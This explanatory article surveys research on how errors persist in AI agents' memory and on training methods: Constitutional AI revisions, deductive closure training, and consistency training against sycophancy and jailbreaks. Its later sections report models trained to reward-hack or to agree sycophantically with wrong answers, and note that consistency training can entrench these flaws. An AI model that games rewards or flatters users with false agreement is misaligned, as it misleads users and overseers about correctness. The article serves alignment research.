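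Deleting a bad note may not be enough to remove the error. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent can follow a bad rule, store a record of what it did and later infer the same rule from that record. They compared agents that saved their lessons with agents that wrote new lessons for each task from past records and then discarded them. With Llama 4 Scout, the agents that discarded their lessons completed 54.7% of new household tasks, and those that saved them completed 26.7%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the gap was much smaller, at 96.0% and 92.7%. The associations they found between old and new lessons fit their explanation but don't prove that the old lessons caused the new ones.

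Saving lessons can still be better than saving nothing. Across three models and three sets of tasks, Reflexion averaged 52.9%, while ReAct, which carries nothing over between tasks, averaged 40.6%. Agents that stored only records of what happened averaged 53.5%, and those that stored only their lessons averaged 49.0%.

*When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how long an error lasts by planting a false statement in one of a model's replies. The statement could spread through notes the software saved, or through the user's next question, if it assumed the statement was true. The researchers tested the two routes separately in 144 conversations, using models with 7 billion weights. The error generally faded, but it lasted longer when it was in the saved notes. Sometimes it disappeared from the model's ordinary replies but came back when the researchers asked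 about the fact directly. Correcting the notes removed 70.2% of the remaining error, correcting the questions removed 27.5%, and correcting both removed 98.3%.

A false value in an agent's memory can do less harm when the memory also holds evidence for the right answer. For *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers planted false values in an agent's memory, and 80% of them were still there at the end of the conversation. The false values raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence for the right answer, but by only 10 points when it did. This fits the conditional view, since the agent can notice a conflict only if it has something to compare the false value with.

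Even then, the agent may not correct the error. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent whose memory recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. A new observation showed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. The agent corrected its location but kept the claim about the pot, even after further observations of the empty pot. Its record of the location later became wrong again. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory had linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. The agent recognized that the answer to a new problem was 61, but doubled it and answered 122. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

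### Training on revised answers

Developers can also train a model on its revisions, which changes the weights and so affects every new conversation. Anthropic described an early example in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A model answered a harmful request, criticized its answer according to a written principle and then revised it. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the revised answers so that it would give similar answers without writing a critique first. In a later stage, a model compared pairs of answers using the principles, and Anthropic used its choices as a reward signal for reinforcement learning.

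People who compared the models judged the one trained on revisions less harmful than the assistant that had written the first drafts. The principles gave the model a standard for judging each draft, but fine-tuning teaches it the revised answer even if the critique made that answer worse.

### Training on what follows from a claim

Deductive closure training applies a similar idea to factual beliefs. In the version that uses no outside facts, which Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, tested on the now old Llama 2-7B, it works as follows:

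1. The model writes a set of claims.
2. For each claim, it writes other claims that would follow from it or contradict it.
3. The model estimates how likely each claim is to be true, and software chooses the most probable set of true and false labels that contains no conflict.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the labeled claims.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the claim that Meiji was the last emperor of Japan, and 0.9 to the claim that his son succeeded him. The claims can't both be true. The score is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for accepting only the first, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for accepting only the second, and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 for rejecting both. The software therefore labels the first claim false, even though the model gave it a probability above 0.5. But if the model had assigned only 0.3 to the son's succession, accepting only the first claim would have scored highest,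 at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and training would have strengthened a false belief.

Training raised accuracy on a test of factual claims from 71.7% to 83.5%. Without the step that removes conflicts, accuracy reached only 77.5%. Akyürek and colleagues also tested the model on pairs of contradictory statements, for example that the actor Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. Training reduced the share of pairs in which the model called both statements true from 34.4% to 19.2%. When they generated only contradictions in step 2, that share fell to 12.0%, but the model got both statements right slightly less often than with the full method.

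The method also helped a model apply new facts to questions that weren't in its training. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten new facts, the model correctly answered 0.7% of questions that required combining them with other knowledge. After training on the facts and their consequences, it correctly answered up to 41.7%. With 1,000 new facts, the best result was 15.4%. In another test, the model learned who a celebrity's parent was and then was asked to name the parent's child. Accuracy on these reversed questions rose from 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 48.3% with the method. Accuracy on questions in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%.

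The first of these tests used deliberately false facts that the model could not already know, so the results also show how a mistaken revision could spread. Akyürek and colleagues warn that the method may preserve a model's false beliefs in some subjects, and that someone could use it to make misinformation more consistent.

### Training answers to agree

Most training scores each answer separately. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should also train models on how their answers to related questions fit together. Consistency training does a version of this by teaching a model to respond the same way to inputs that differ only in irrelevant ways.

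In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a plain question. The developers then add a misleading cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is 14, and fine-tune the model to give its original answer. Activation consistency training uses the same pairs of inputs but trains the model's internal states to match instead of its answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared the two methods. According to *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), both reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Training on the model's answers protected better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules, while training on its internal states had almost no effect on how often it refused harmless requests.

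Both methods treat the answer to the plain question as the one to keep, without checking that it is right. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when a model is already flawed. They trained open models to have one of four flaws, then applied seven consistency methods. Five of the methods produced new answers for the model to learn from, and the other two were the ones just described. The last two columns give the average change in how often the flaw appeared, in percentage points:

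| Flaw | Runs in which training on new answers reduced it | Change after matching internal states | Change after matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Broad harmful behavior after narrow training | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Relying on a misleading pattern in the data | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy usually got worse. The researchers tested for it by having a user state a wrong answer, such as that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6), and counting how often the model agreed. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is harder to remove than reward hacking because it is more uniform. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms.

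One of the seven methods had the model revise its own draft and then learn from the revised version, much like the revision stage of Constitutional AI but without the principles. It reduced reward hacking by about 10 points but increased sycophancy by 7.8. When models learned from their first drafts instead, sycophancy fell by 0.7 points, so the revisions seem to have caused the increase.

These results don't contradict the earlier success against sycophancy. The earlier experiments used ordinary models, whose answers to plain questions were usually not sycophantic, while Africa and Mani's models often gave flawed answers even without a misleading cue. Sycophancy also increased mainly in models without earlier training on human feedback. Among versions of Llama 3.1, the increase averaged 19.8 points in those models and was close to zero in models with that training.

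Training for agreement can also fail to specify which belief should change. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's stated rules and behavior agree. If the stated rule is to refuse a certain kind of request but the model complies, training may teach the model either to refuse or to state a looser rule.
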